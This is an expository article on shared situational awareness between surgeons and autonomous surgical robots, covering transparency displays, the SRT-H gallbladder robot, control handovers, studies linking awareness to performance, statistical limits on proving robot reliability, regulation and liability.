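Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simulated task in which people directed a group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked some outside information. People made better decisions about when to follow the agent as the display covered more of the model's levels, without taking longer to respond or reporting more workload.

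In a related experiment, also from 2016, Julia Wright and colleagues had volunteers guide a convoy with help from a route-planning agent whose suggestions were right about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the agent's reasons helped the volunteers reject bad suggestions, but when the display gave more detail about the reasoning, they did worse and accepted more bad suggestions. Neither experiment involved surgery, but together they suggest that a short reason next to the clip would help more than a full account of how the software reached its label.

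Robotic scrub nurses, which pass instruments to the surgeon, give very little of this information. Engineers have worked mostly on getting these robots to detect what the surgeon needs. With Gestonurse, which Mithun Jacob and colleagues described in 2012, the surgeon asks for an instrument with a hand gesture and a robot arm delivers it. The surgeon learns how the robot interpreted the gesture mainly by seeing which instrument arrives. Discovering a mistake this late is tolerable with forceps, which the surgeon can hand back, but not with a clip.

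### Previews, confidence maps and 3D overlays

A motion preview shows where the robot is about to go, usually as a line or a transparent copy of the instrument. Eric Rosen, David Whitney and colleagues tested one in 2017 with an ordinary robot arm. Thirty-two people judged whether the arm's planned path would hit blocks on a table. They were faster and more accurate when a headset drew the path over the real arm than when they saw it on a flat screen.

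The blocks stayed still. In an operation, the robot would have to stop or redraw the path over the live picture whenever the tissue moved.

A confidence map colours each part of the picture according to the software's confidence in what it has identified there. The cystic duct might be green near the gallbladder, where the view is clear, and amber further down, where fat hides the junction with the common bile duct. The map would show the surgeon where to dissect next, which a single figure of 92% for the whole duct can't do. The colours are useful only if the confidence scores behind them are calibrated.

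Even good confidence figures may not improve decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. They mostly had no knowledge of their own to use when the AI was unsure. A surgeon who sees amber on a confidence map can dissect further or take an X-ray, so the maps may be more useful in surgery, though this needs testing.

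Overlays draw hidden anatomy from a scan on top of the camera picture. Depth is hard to judge in them, because a tumour drawn over the surface of an organ can seem to float above it. *Interactive 3D Cutaway Visualization for Subsurface Target Localization in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such an overlay with Virtual Box, a display that shows a three-dimensional model of the scene with a box-shaped piece cut out of the surface. The user can move the box, see the target and the instrument tip inside it, and turn the whole model to look from the side.

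Fifteen engineering students, who had all used a da Vinci before, steered an instrument to targets in a tank of water. The targets existed only in the displays, so there was no tissue to guide or obstruct the students. Each student made six attempts with each display, and an ultrasound scan then measured how far the instrument's tip was from the target.

| | Overlay | Virtual Box |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from target | 12.9 mm | 5.0 mm |
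| Average error in depth | 9.5 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Average time | 21.6 s | 32.6 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 34.8 | 29.3 |

All 15 students were more accurate with Virtual Box, and 14 preferred it. Most of the improvement in accuracy was in depth, as one would expect from a display that lets people look from the side. The difference in workload could be due to chance.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to an operation. The overlay was misaligned with the camera picture by an average of about 26 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide, which may have put the overlay at a disadvantage. Virtual Box showed a surface reconstructed before the trials, so in a patient it would become outdated as the tissue moved. The students also controlled Virtual Box with a mouse, which a surgeon can't do while holding two instruments. And a 5 mm miss is still large next to a duct only a few millimetres wide.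 Virtual Box seems best suited to planning an approach during a pause.

### When extra information gets in the way

Virtual Box cost the students 11 seconds. A more serious cost is that people stop noticing what the display doesn't point out.

Benjamin Dixon and colleagues demonstrated this in 2013 in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*. They asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope to a target in a cadaver's sinuses. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture, and 15 saw it with important structures outlined. The researchers had also put two unexpected things in plain view near the target, a screw and signs of a serious complication.

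The outlines made people more accurate, with a median error of 2.1 mm compared with 4.1 mm without them. But only one of the 15 people with outlines noticed either of the unexpected things, compared with 12 of the 17 people without them. An overlay that helps a surgeon steer towards the cystic duct could therefore make the surgeon less likely to notice bleeding beside it.

This is a good reason to be selective. The mode of each arm and its next action could stay in a corner of the screen, because the surgeon may need them at any time. The robot could give its reasons when the surgeon asks, and interrupt only before a step that is hard to undo or when its measurements contradict the plan. Outlines could fade while the surgeon is cutting and return during pauses. Designers would have to run a test like Dixon's to find out whether this works, because surgeons can't report what they didn't notice.

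In a 2023 survey by Lorenzo Cobianchi and colleagues, 650 emergency surgeons from 71 countries generally preferred guidelines, training and the advice of colleagues to AI tools when making decisions. Many knew little about AI, and those who knew less tended to trust it less. The survey covered emergency care decisions in general, so it is only a rough guide to what surgeons would want on a screen during an operation. It does suggest that surgeons would judge an AI system against a trusted colleague, who can tell when they are too busy to listen.

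### SRT-H: instructions in words

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot that clipped and cut tissue on gallbladders outside the body, plans in English. Most robots plan in coordinates, which a surgeon can't check at a glance. SRT-H's software has two neural networks (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One turns the camera image into a short written instruction, and the other moves the arms of a da Vinci surgical robot to carry it out.

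Each time it runs, the planning network produces a task instruction, such as "grab gallbladder" or "place second clip on left tube", and a corrective instruction for getting out of trouble, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also produces a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed. The movement network receives only the corrective instruction if the flag is yes, and only the task instruction if it is no.

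According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the planning network runs every three seconds on the five latest camera frames. The movement network also uses small cameras on the robot's wrists and generates about two seconds of motion at a time.

Both networks learned by copying people. *ImitateCholec* describes a public dataset for the same task, with more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 steps. Some demonstrations began with a mistake. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot's operator would deliberately miss a grasp or misalign the grippers, and then show how to recover. The software could learn from these demonstrations what a failure looks like and which words go with recovering from it.

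The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed all 17 steps on each without human correction. People still loaded new clips and changed the tools, and the robot paused for them. When the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, the planning network issued a correction and the robot clipped only one. It also recovered after overshooting a tube and after missing the gallbladder with its grasper. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it still worked when the researchers changed its starting position and when they added blood-like dye.

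The planning network chose the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds of movement, 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, a 5% error rate means a wrong flag about once a minute. The robot still succeeded because it could look again three seconds later and most of its mistakes did no lasting harm.

Recovering from failed steps matters more as a task gets longer. If a robot succeeded at each step 99% of the time and couldn't recover from a failure, it would complete 17 steps in a row only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). At 95% per step, it would finish fewer than half of its attempts.

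SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but eight is a small sample. A robot that fails on three gallbladders in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight (0.7⁸). In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved less than an expert surgeon and more smoothly, but it was nearly 41% slower. For that comparison, the researchers altered its instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. None of the tests involved a living patient, so there was no breathing or real bleeding.

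SRT-H is useful for shared awareness because its language instructions are part of its control system. A person who reads "place second clip on left tube" sees the command that the movement network will follow, rather than an explanation another program generated afterwards. A person can also replace the planner's instruction with a spoken one, such as "move right arm to the right".

The instruction covers only the first level of Chen's transparency model, leaving out the robot's reasons and its confidence. "Left tube" describes a position in the picture, so a surgeon who reads it can't tell whether the software has identified the tube as the cystic duct. The corrections are small movements, so a surgeon couldn't use them to tell the robot "we're taking an X-ray first". The eight test runs went ahead without human intervention, so they don't show how quickly or reliably a surgeon could correct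 the robot by voice.

Showing every instruction would soon overwhelm the surgeon. The planning network makes 100 decisions in five minutes, but the task has only 17 steps. A screen that updated only when the robot moved to a new step or started to correct itself would be much easier to follow.

### Handing over control

Pilots have a standard way to pass control of an aircraft. The pilot flying says that the other has the controls, the other replies "I have the controls", and the first confirms it. The exchange is meant to ensure that both pilots always agree on who is flying.

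The surgeon and the robot each need specific information when control passes between them. Before the surgeon takes over from a robot operating on a gallbladder, the screen should show what each arm is holding, how hard it is pulling, what the robot has left unfinished and why it is stopping. The arms should stay still until the surgeon is holding the controls and confirms it. Before the robot takes over, it needs to receive the current phase, the next permitted action and a clear order to start. It should then display all three so that the surgeon can check them.

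Scripts like this help human teams. In 2007, Ken Catchpole and colleagues redesigned the handover of children from heart surgery to intensive care, using ideas from Formula 1 pit stops and aviation. After the change, staff left out an average of one piece of information per handover, down from about two. The study compared handovers before and after the change, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

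The most detailed example with a surgical robot that uses machine learning comes from Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, they trained software on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with ordinary keyhole instruments. They then used the software and two robot arms to attempt the operation on four other live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

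In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with those in the recordings, and then handed control to the robot. The surgeon pressed a key to signal each new phase to the robot and could take back control at any moment. The robot could switch on the current only if five conditions held, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and a safety switch under the operator's control.

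In three of the four rabbits, the robot went from reaching for the appendix to cutting it without the surgeon touching the instruments, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. All four animals were alive a week later.

The fourth attempt failed at the handover. A robot arm can reach the same point with its joints bent in different ways, and the surgeon had handed over the left arm in an awkward posture. A safety program stopped the arm before it could move, and the surgeon finished by hand. The position check compared the angle, rotation and depth of each instrument but not the posture of the arm's joints, so it could not detect this problem. Two of the successful runs began with two of the six measurements outside the range in the recordings, so the check may also have been too strict about those measurements.

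The robot also depended heavily on the key presses. Yee and colleagues built software to recognise the phase from the camera image, but in the rabbits its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the robot's control steps. With four phases, random guessing would do about as well. In simulation, an earlier version of the robot grasped, lifted and closed on the tissue safely in 81% of trials when it received the true phase, but in only 25% when it relied on recognition software trained on the demonstration videos.

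The surgeon kept the robot's situation model correct by pressing a key once per phase. This is worth the effort in a half-minute task with four phases. It would be harder in a two-hour operation in which the surgeon moves back and forth between steps and may forget to press the key.

SRT-H has no reported live-animal test. Yee and colleagues mention another group's robot that learned in simulation and then assisted in a live animal by pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. The work in rabbits went further by including the cut, but involved four attempts on a single day.

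### After a surprise

When something unexpected happens, everyone's understanding can become outdated at once. In *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025) studied how six Danish teams talked about such a moment. Each team had just done a simulated kidney operation in which the patient suddenly bled heavily. If a team couldn't stop the bleeding, it had to remove the robot from the patient and open the abdomen.

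In one team, the console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert to open surgery, and nobody answered. An assistant nurse explained that people get so caught up in their own tasks that they forget to reply. He thought they had all known what was about to happen. The team may well have had shared awareness without common ground, because the surgeon at the console had no way to see whether the others knew.

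The assistant surgeon often filled these gaps. From the table, the assistant could see the anaesthesia staff's faces and pass messages between them and the console surgeon. One console surgeon was grateful for unprompted updates on the patient's condition. But several people held back to avoid disturbing the surgeon, and the assistants had to relay messages while doing their own work.

Both anaesthesiologists who took part doubted the console surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped. One pointed out that blood could be collecting outside the camera's view. She was right to want another source of evidence, such as the patient's blood pressure or a look around with the camera. A robot that relied on the same camera view as the surgeon wouldn't provide a separate check.

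If a bleed like this happened during the gallbladder operation, the team would first stop the robot safely. The surgeon would then say what had happened and state the new goal, and someone would enter it. The robot should discard its old plan and measurements, take new images, and display the updated state for the surgeon to check. It could start again with a harmless action, like holding tissue, before the team let it place a clip.

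Some software can't follow a surgeon back to an earlier step. The phase recogniser that Yee and colleagues built could only move forwards, because the phases of their task always came in the same order. On dead tissue in the laboratory, it typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds and had to stay there. A forward-only rule prevents the software from switching rapidly between labels when all goes well, but if the surgeon went from clipping back to dissection after a bleed, it would leave the robot stuck in the wrong phase until a person reset it.

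Practice helps, though written procedures can slow people down at first. Less experienced members of the Danish teams said the flowchart for removing the robot helped them do their tasks but also delayed them, because they mentally went through everyone else's tasks before starting their own. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for the most frequent da Vinci Xi malfunctions, based on operating room recordings and the system's service history.

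A debriefing after the operation lets the team find misunderstandings that did no harm. With an autonomous robot, they could replay its log next to the video to see when its plan stopped matching the surgeon's. They would also need a recording of the room, because the log wouldn't show that the surgeon had asked a question and nobody had answered.

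## Is shared awareness necessary for safe teamwork?

Replaying a log after the operation can only help later patients. To protect the patient on the table, the surgeon has to catch the robot's mistakes as they happen. The National Academies call situational awareness "critical to effective performance", which could mean only that it helps. The stronger claim, that a surgeon and a robot can't work together safely without shared awareness, needs an argument. It usually goes like this:

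1. A robot that acts on its own will sometimes be wrong, and patients need the supervising surgeon as a safeguard.
2. A safeguard has to notice errors and correct them in time.
3. To do that, the surgeon must know the true state of the operation, what the robot takes that state to be, and what the robot will do next.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't quite show that shared awareness is necessary. A surgeon who knows that the robot has mislabelled a duct can stop it from placing the clip, although the two don't share awareness of which duct it is. If the surgeon had made the same mistake, they would share that awareness, and the surgeon would let the robot place the clip.

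The argument therefore supports a slightly different requirement, that the surgeon be able to notice when the robot's model of the situation differs from the surgeon's own assessment and resolve the difference before the robot takes a dangerous step.

### How much does the surgeon have to know?

A surgeon can sometimes stop an error without knowing the robot's estimates. If the clip applier is moving slowly towards a tube that should not be clipped, the surgeon only has to see it and press stop.

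This is harder when the movement is fast or ambiguous. A clip applier might take three seconds to reach the wrong duct, which leaves little time to respond. If the right duct is next to it, the surgeon might not be able to tell where the applier is heading for the first two seconds, and would then have only one second to respond. If the screen shows the target before the applier moves, the surgeon has the full three seconds, plus any time the robot waits for approval.

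The surgeon doesn't always need to know the true state of the operation either. Doubt is enough to justify stopping, though not continuing, so a surgeon who can't tell the two ducts apart can refuse the clip and order an X-ray.

Not every error needs to be prevented, either. The National Academies describe "on-the-loop" supervision of systems that act too fast, or handle too much data, for people to manage directly. The supervisor isn't expected to prevent each error, but can switch the system off or change how it behaves. This could work for a robot that moves the camera, because a bad view does little harm, but not for a robot that cuts ducts.

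The argument is therefore strongest for steps that are hard to undo and whose errors are hard to see from the movement alone.

### How well does awareness predict performance?

If awareness matters for safety, people with better awareness should usually perform better. The best-known evidence is Endsley's meta-analysis (online 2019, print 2021), which the National Academies cite as finding 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46 for SAGAT, in which participants answer questions while a simulation is frozen, and 0.41 for SPAM, in which they answer while the task continues. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

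Those averages are too high, because Endsley included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. She reasoned, sensibly, that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but she judged relevance by whether the result was significant. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so the average of the included correlations is bound to be fairly high.

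In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 38 of the papers using all 241 correlations reported in them, and the average fell to 0.29. In a wider meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, Bakdash (2021) found an average of 0.26, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may do slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

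Research on teams gives similar results. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) combined 107 studies of shared mental models and of how well team members know who knows what. The average correlation with performance was 0.35, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team. Shared knowledge mattered most in teams that had little else to help them coordinate, and less where lines of authority were clear, as they are between a surgeon and a robot. The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which knowing who knows what predicted performance better than having the same knowledge did, which fits the idea of distributed awareness.

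#### Evidence from medical teams

The strongest correlation comes from surgery itself. In *The influence of non-technical performance on technical outcome in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Mishra, Catchpole and colleagues observed 26 planned keyhole gallbladder removals. Surgeons made an average of 2.6 technical errors per operation, and those with higher awareness scores made fewer (correlation −0.72).

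That figure probably overstates the effect of awareness. The observers scored awareness and errors during the same operations, so a surgeon who made a visible mistake may have seemed less aware. A badly inflamed gallbladder could also make a surgeon less sure of the anatomy and more prone to errors.

*A Simulation‐based Approach to Measuring Team Situational Awareness in Emergency Medicine* (Rosenman, Dixon and colleagues, 2018) directly measured how much team members agreed about the situation in 41 three-person teams that had just treated a simulated emergency. Agreement between members averaged 61%, and teams that agreed more gave better care. But the teams' own sense of how well they understood each other did not correlate with their measured agreement. A surgeon's sense of shared awareness with a robot may be just as unreliable.

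Agreement may make a team faster without making it more likely to succeed. Coolen and colleagues found that in simulated pediatric emergencies, teams that agreed on the main problem reached their treatment goals sooner. These teams were not significantly more likely to reach their goals within the 20 minutes allowed, but only 13 of the 72 simulations ended in failure, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

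A better test is to improve some teams' awareness and see whether their patients get better care. Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues tried this in *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* (2021), a randomised trial with 20 intensive care teams and simulated patients. Eleven teams received two hours of teaching about awareness. Their leadership scores rose from 2.67 to 3.17 out of 4, while the other teams' scores barely changed. But the teaching did not significantly improve SAGAT scores or how completely the teams assessed and treated the patient. Because awareness didn't measurably improve, the trial can't show whether better awareness would have led to better treatment.

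None of these studies included an autonomous surgical robot.

### Why can't a correlation show necessity?

Awareness is necessary for success if nobody succeeds without it. A correlation measures something else, as two invented sets of 100 operations show.

| | Aware, went well | Aware, went badly | Unaware, went well | Unaware, went badly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 |
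| **Hospital B** | 20 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 0.17 |

At Hospital A, the correlation equals the average that Niler and colleagues found. Awareness clearly helps there, but it isn't necessary, because 30 of the 50 operations without it still went well. At Hospital B, no operation went well without awareness, so it may be necessary there. Yet the correlation is only half as large as at Hospital A, because the operations were so difficult that awareness usually wasn't enough.

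Neither a correlation of 0.26 nor one of 0.72 can therefore settle whether awareness is necessary or show that it caused the better results. Skilled surgeons may have both better awareness and steadier hands, and a smooth operation leaves more attention for keeping track of what is happening.

A few lucky operations wouldn't refute the claim either, because a risky operation can still end without injury, just as a person can cross a road with closed eyes and reach the other side unhurt. Refuting it would take a way of working that keeps injuries rare even when the surgeon doesn't know what the robot is acting on.

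### The Tufts experiment

*Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), by Gervits, Thurston and colleagues at Tufts University, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing shared knowledge in a team of people and robots. Thirty-six people each played an astronaut on a virtual spacecraft orbiting Mars. Their main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map, using coordinates that a rover announced once a minute. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in the spacecraft's three wings kept getting damaged. Either of two robots could repair a damaged tube, but only after the participant had found it and switched it off. The robots patrolled by themselves but obeyed spoken commands.

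The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In one, both robots shared one store of knowledge, so each knew the other's current location and which tubes it had repaired. In the other, each robot had its own store and received information about the other only if the participant passed it on, which participants rarely did.

| Average result | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
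|---|---|---|
| Score (time lasted × map accuracy) | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Time the team lasted | 516 s | 689 s |
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Participant's self-rated awareness | 5.73 | 5.59 |

Teams did much better when the robots shared their knowledge. Robots that didn't share knowledge more often ended up in the same wing, or went to one the other had just dealt with, and each move between wings took about 30 seconds. Robots that shared their knowledge also needed less attention, so people could concentrate on the map.

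The analysis covers only 26 people, 13 in each group. Gervits and colleagues excluded another two because of technical problems and eight because their teams lasted barely longer than the minimum possible time or they scored zero on the map. The experiment measured both of these outcomes, so excluding those eight could have changed the size of the difference between the groups.

The more important limit is that the two robots shared a model with each other, not with the person. Participants rated their own awareness about the same in both groups. Gervits and colleagues suggest that robots with shared knowledge gave more accurate answers to questions, which may have brought the person's understanding closer to the robots', but they didn't measure this. If anything, the experiment shows a team doing better without a detectable rise in human awareness. Self-ratings are a weak measure, though,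 and the researchers recommend SAGAT for future studies.

The surgical equivalent would be two robot arms that use the same estimate of where the cystic duct is. They would get in each other's way less often. But if the estimate was wrong, both would act on it, and sharing it would not help the surgeon notice the error.

### Could simple limits protect the patient instead?

Some safeguards work without anyone understanding the situation. A force limit stops or slows the robot when it pushes or pulls too hard. A virtual boundary keeps its instruments out of a marked region. Both can react faster than a surgeon, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

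A force limit can prevent a torn artery, but it can't prevent a clip on the wrong duct, because closing a clip on the common bile duct takes no unusual force. The right limit also depends on the patient. Inflamed tissue may tear under a pull that healthy tissue would withstand, so someone has to recognise the inflammation and lower the limit.

A virtual boundary can protect a particular structure only if the registration is correct. Suppose the boundary lies 3 mm from a nerve and the robot cuts right up to it. If registration errors towards the nerve follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the tool reaches the nerve in about 0.13% of operations. If the standard deviation is 2 mm, the tool reaches the nerve in about 6.7% of operations, roughly fifty times as often.

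The boundary is also a poor backup for the robot's aim when both use the same registration, because an error that sends the tool to the wrong place also shifts the boundary. A force sensor provides a separate check, since it measures contact without relying on the registration. In bone surgery, a sudden change in resistance might show that the drill has broken through.

These limits reduce how much the surgeon has to watch for, but they don't remove the need for understanding. Some of that understanding is instead needed before the operation, when someone has to choose the limits and check the registration. During the operation, the surgeon still has to catch errors the limits weren't designed for, such as a gentle movement to the wrong duct inside the permitted region.

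### Could a robot be reliable enough to work unsupervised?

In laser eye surgery, nobody expects the surgeon to judge each pulse. If a robot made almost no errors, a supervisor might do more harm than good by interrupting operations that were going well.

The point at which this happens depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the share of operations in which the robot would injure the patient if nobody stopped it, *d* the share of those errors the surgeon catches, and *f* the share of good operations the surgeon stops needlessly. Let *H* be the harm from an injury and *h* the harm from a needless stop. Supervision does more good than harm when

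*pdH* > (1 − *p*)*fh*.

Suppose the surgeon catches 70% of errors and needlessly stops 10% of good operations, and an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Supervision then benefits patients overall only if the robot would injure more than about one in 7,000 without it. A robot could in principle be safer than that, so supervision isn't necessary for every possible robot.

The difficulty is showing that a real robot is that good. If a robot fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper limit on the failure rate by asking which value of *p* would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

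(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the "rule of three", works well for large *n* but overstates the limit when *n* is small.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
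| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 21,000 | 0.014% | 0.014% |

SRT-H's eight successes on eight gallbladders are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Surgeons are often estimated to injure the bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a robot does no worse, its makers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury. To show that it had reached the one-in-7,000 rate in the example, they would need about 21,000, or about 33,000 if there were a single failure.

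The trials must also resemble the operations the robot will later perform, which SRT-H's tests outside the body did not. A software update can make earlier results less relevant. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI can become less accurate even without an update, because patients or ways of operating change.

Engineers can also support the case for a robot in other ways, for example by testing its parts separately and running thousands of simulated operations. That may be enough for a narrow task in stable conditions, but for soft-tissue surgery, most of the evidence will probably have to come from years of supervised use. Every error that a surgeon stopped should be recorded as a failure of the robot. Otherwise, good supervision would make the robot look safe enough to operate unsupervised.

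### Would the surgeon have too much to know?

A robot may update its joint angles and image labels many times a second. Safe teamwork cannot require the surgeon to know all of this, because no surgeon could, and trying would distract them from the patient.

Shared awareness covers only what both the surgeon and the robot need to know, and the surgeon needs much of that information only just before a risky step.

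People are poor at noticing some robot errors even when they are looking for them, so surgeons may not be able to reliably achieve the awareness that the argument demands. That awareness can still be necessary. If a surgeon can't tell whether a registration is right and no other check can verify it, hospitals shouldn't let the robot drill based on it.

### What do regulators require?

Regulators mostly require that people can use a device safely and step in when it goes wrong. No known rule sets a minimum level of shared awareness.

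In the United States, a surgical robot can reach the market by three routes. Guzman and colleagues explain that the 510(k) route is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk.

The FDA guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how device makers should study users, though they may meet the legal requirements in another way. The maker identifies *critical tasks*, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and then tests whether typical users can perform them with the final design in realistic simulated use. The analysis covers whether users can perceive the information they need, interpret it correctly and act on it.

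Stopping the gallbladder robot from clipping the wrong duct would be an obvious critical task, so the test should include some wrong labels. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. If all 15 surgeons caught the error, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 18%. Such tests are mainly useful for finding design faults and their causes, rather than for estimating how often surgeons will make a mistake.

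Two international documents deal more directly with robots. The standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives makers of medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy guidance on analysing risks and designing for the user, including how the equipment and its operator divide the work. As a technical report, it sets no requirements of its own.

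The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring awareness. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
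- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For a robot that is pressing on a bleeding vessel, a safe halt may mean keeping the pressure on.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the Act will apply on top of the EU's existing medical device rules, but that some purely ancillary AI features may not count as high-risk unless their failure would endanger health. Software that chooses where to place a clip would be hard to call ancillary.

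Article 14 concerns what the person can understand and do. It doesn't require the robot to track what the surgeon believes or intends. A robot with a clear display and a good stop button could still follow a plan that the surgeon had abandoned.

Guzman and colleagues propose stricter rules for technology that can start an irreversible action by itself, including extensive clinical trials, mandatory training and triggers for automatic shutdown. They also point out that current rules have no standard measure of registration performance, even though many other protections depend on it. For software that highlights anatomy in gallbladder surgery, they want makers to show that it both recognizes anatomy accurately and leads to fewer bile duct injuries.

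### Who is responsible when the surgeon couldn't have known?

Cho and colleagues write that legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome of surgery remains with people, however much the technology helps. This doesn't make the surgeon legally liable for every injury. In many legal systems, a patient who sues a surgeon for negligence has to show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon. If a competent surgeon would have made the same checks and also missed the error, the claim will usually fail.

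The patient may then have a claim against the maker, if the robot was defective or came without a proper warning. The hospital may be liable if it maintained the robot badly or let an untrained surgeon use it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon. The case concerned a prostate operation in which the surgeon controlled the robot throughout. No court is known to have decided who is liable when an autonomous surgical robot injures a patient and the surgeon had no way to see the error coming.

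Such cases will be hard to decide, because an injury may occur even when every part worked as designed. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, point out that interactions between components managed by different organisations can cause harm even if none of the organisations acted incompetently. Guzman and colleagues add that current rules leave responsibility unclear when one company makes the robot and another writes its software. A badly injured patient could therefore be unable to prove a claim against anyone.

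The EU has made such claims somewhat easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that one is likely.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest settling responsibility in advance with "Robo-Terms", modeled on Incoterms, the standard trade terms that determine whether the buyer or the seller bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. For the gallbladder robot, such a term might hold the manufacturer responsible for the accuracy of the robot's labels, the hospital for keeping the cameras calibrated, and the surgeon for checking the anatomy before approving a clip. Such an agreement could divide the cost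 of an injury among them, but it shouldn't limit what the patient can claim.

Without clear rules, the surgeon may get the blame simply for being the person nearest to the injury. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator can end up absorbing the blame for a system they had little control over.

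A surgeon's approval of a clip could be used to blame the surgeon for the software's mistake. Suppose the screen showed "cystic duct, 92% confidence", the surgeon pressed "approve", and the tube was actually the common bile duct. From the log, the surgeon would seem to have had the relevant information and made the wrong decision. But if labels with that score were right only two times in three, the surgeon could not have known this from the screen. The maker could have found out by testing the software.
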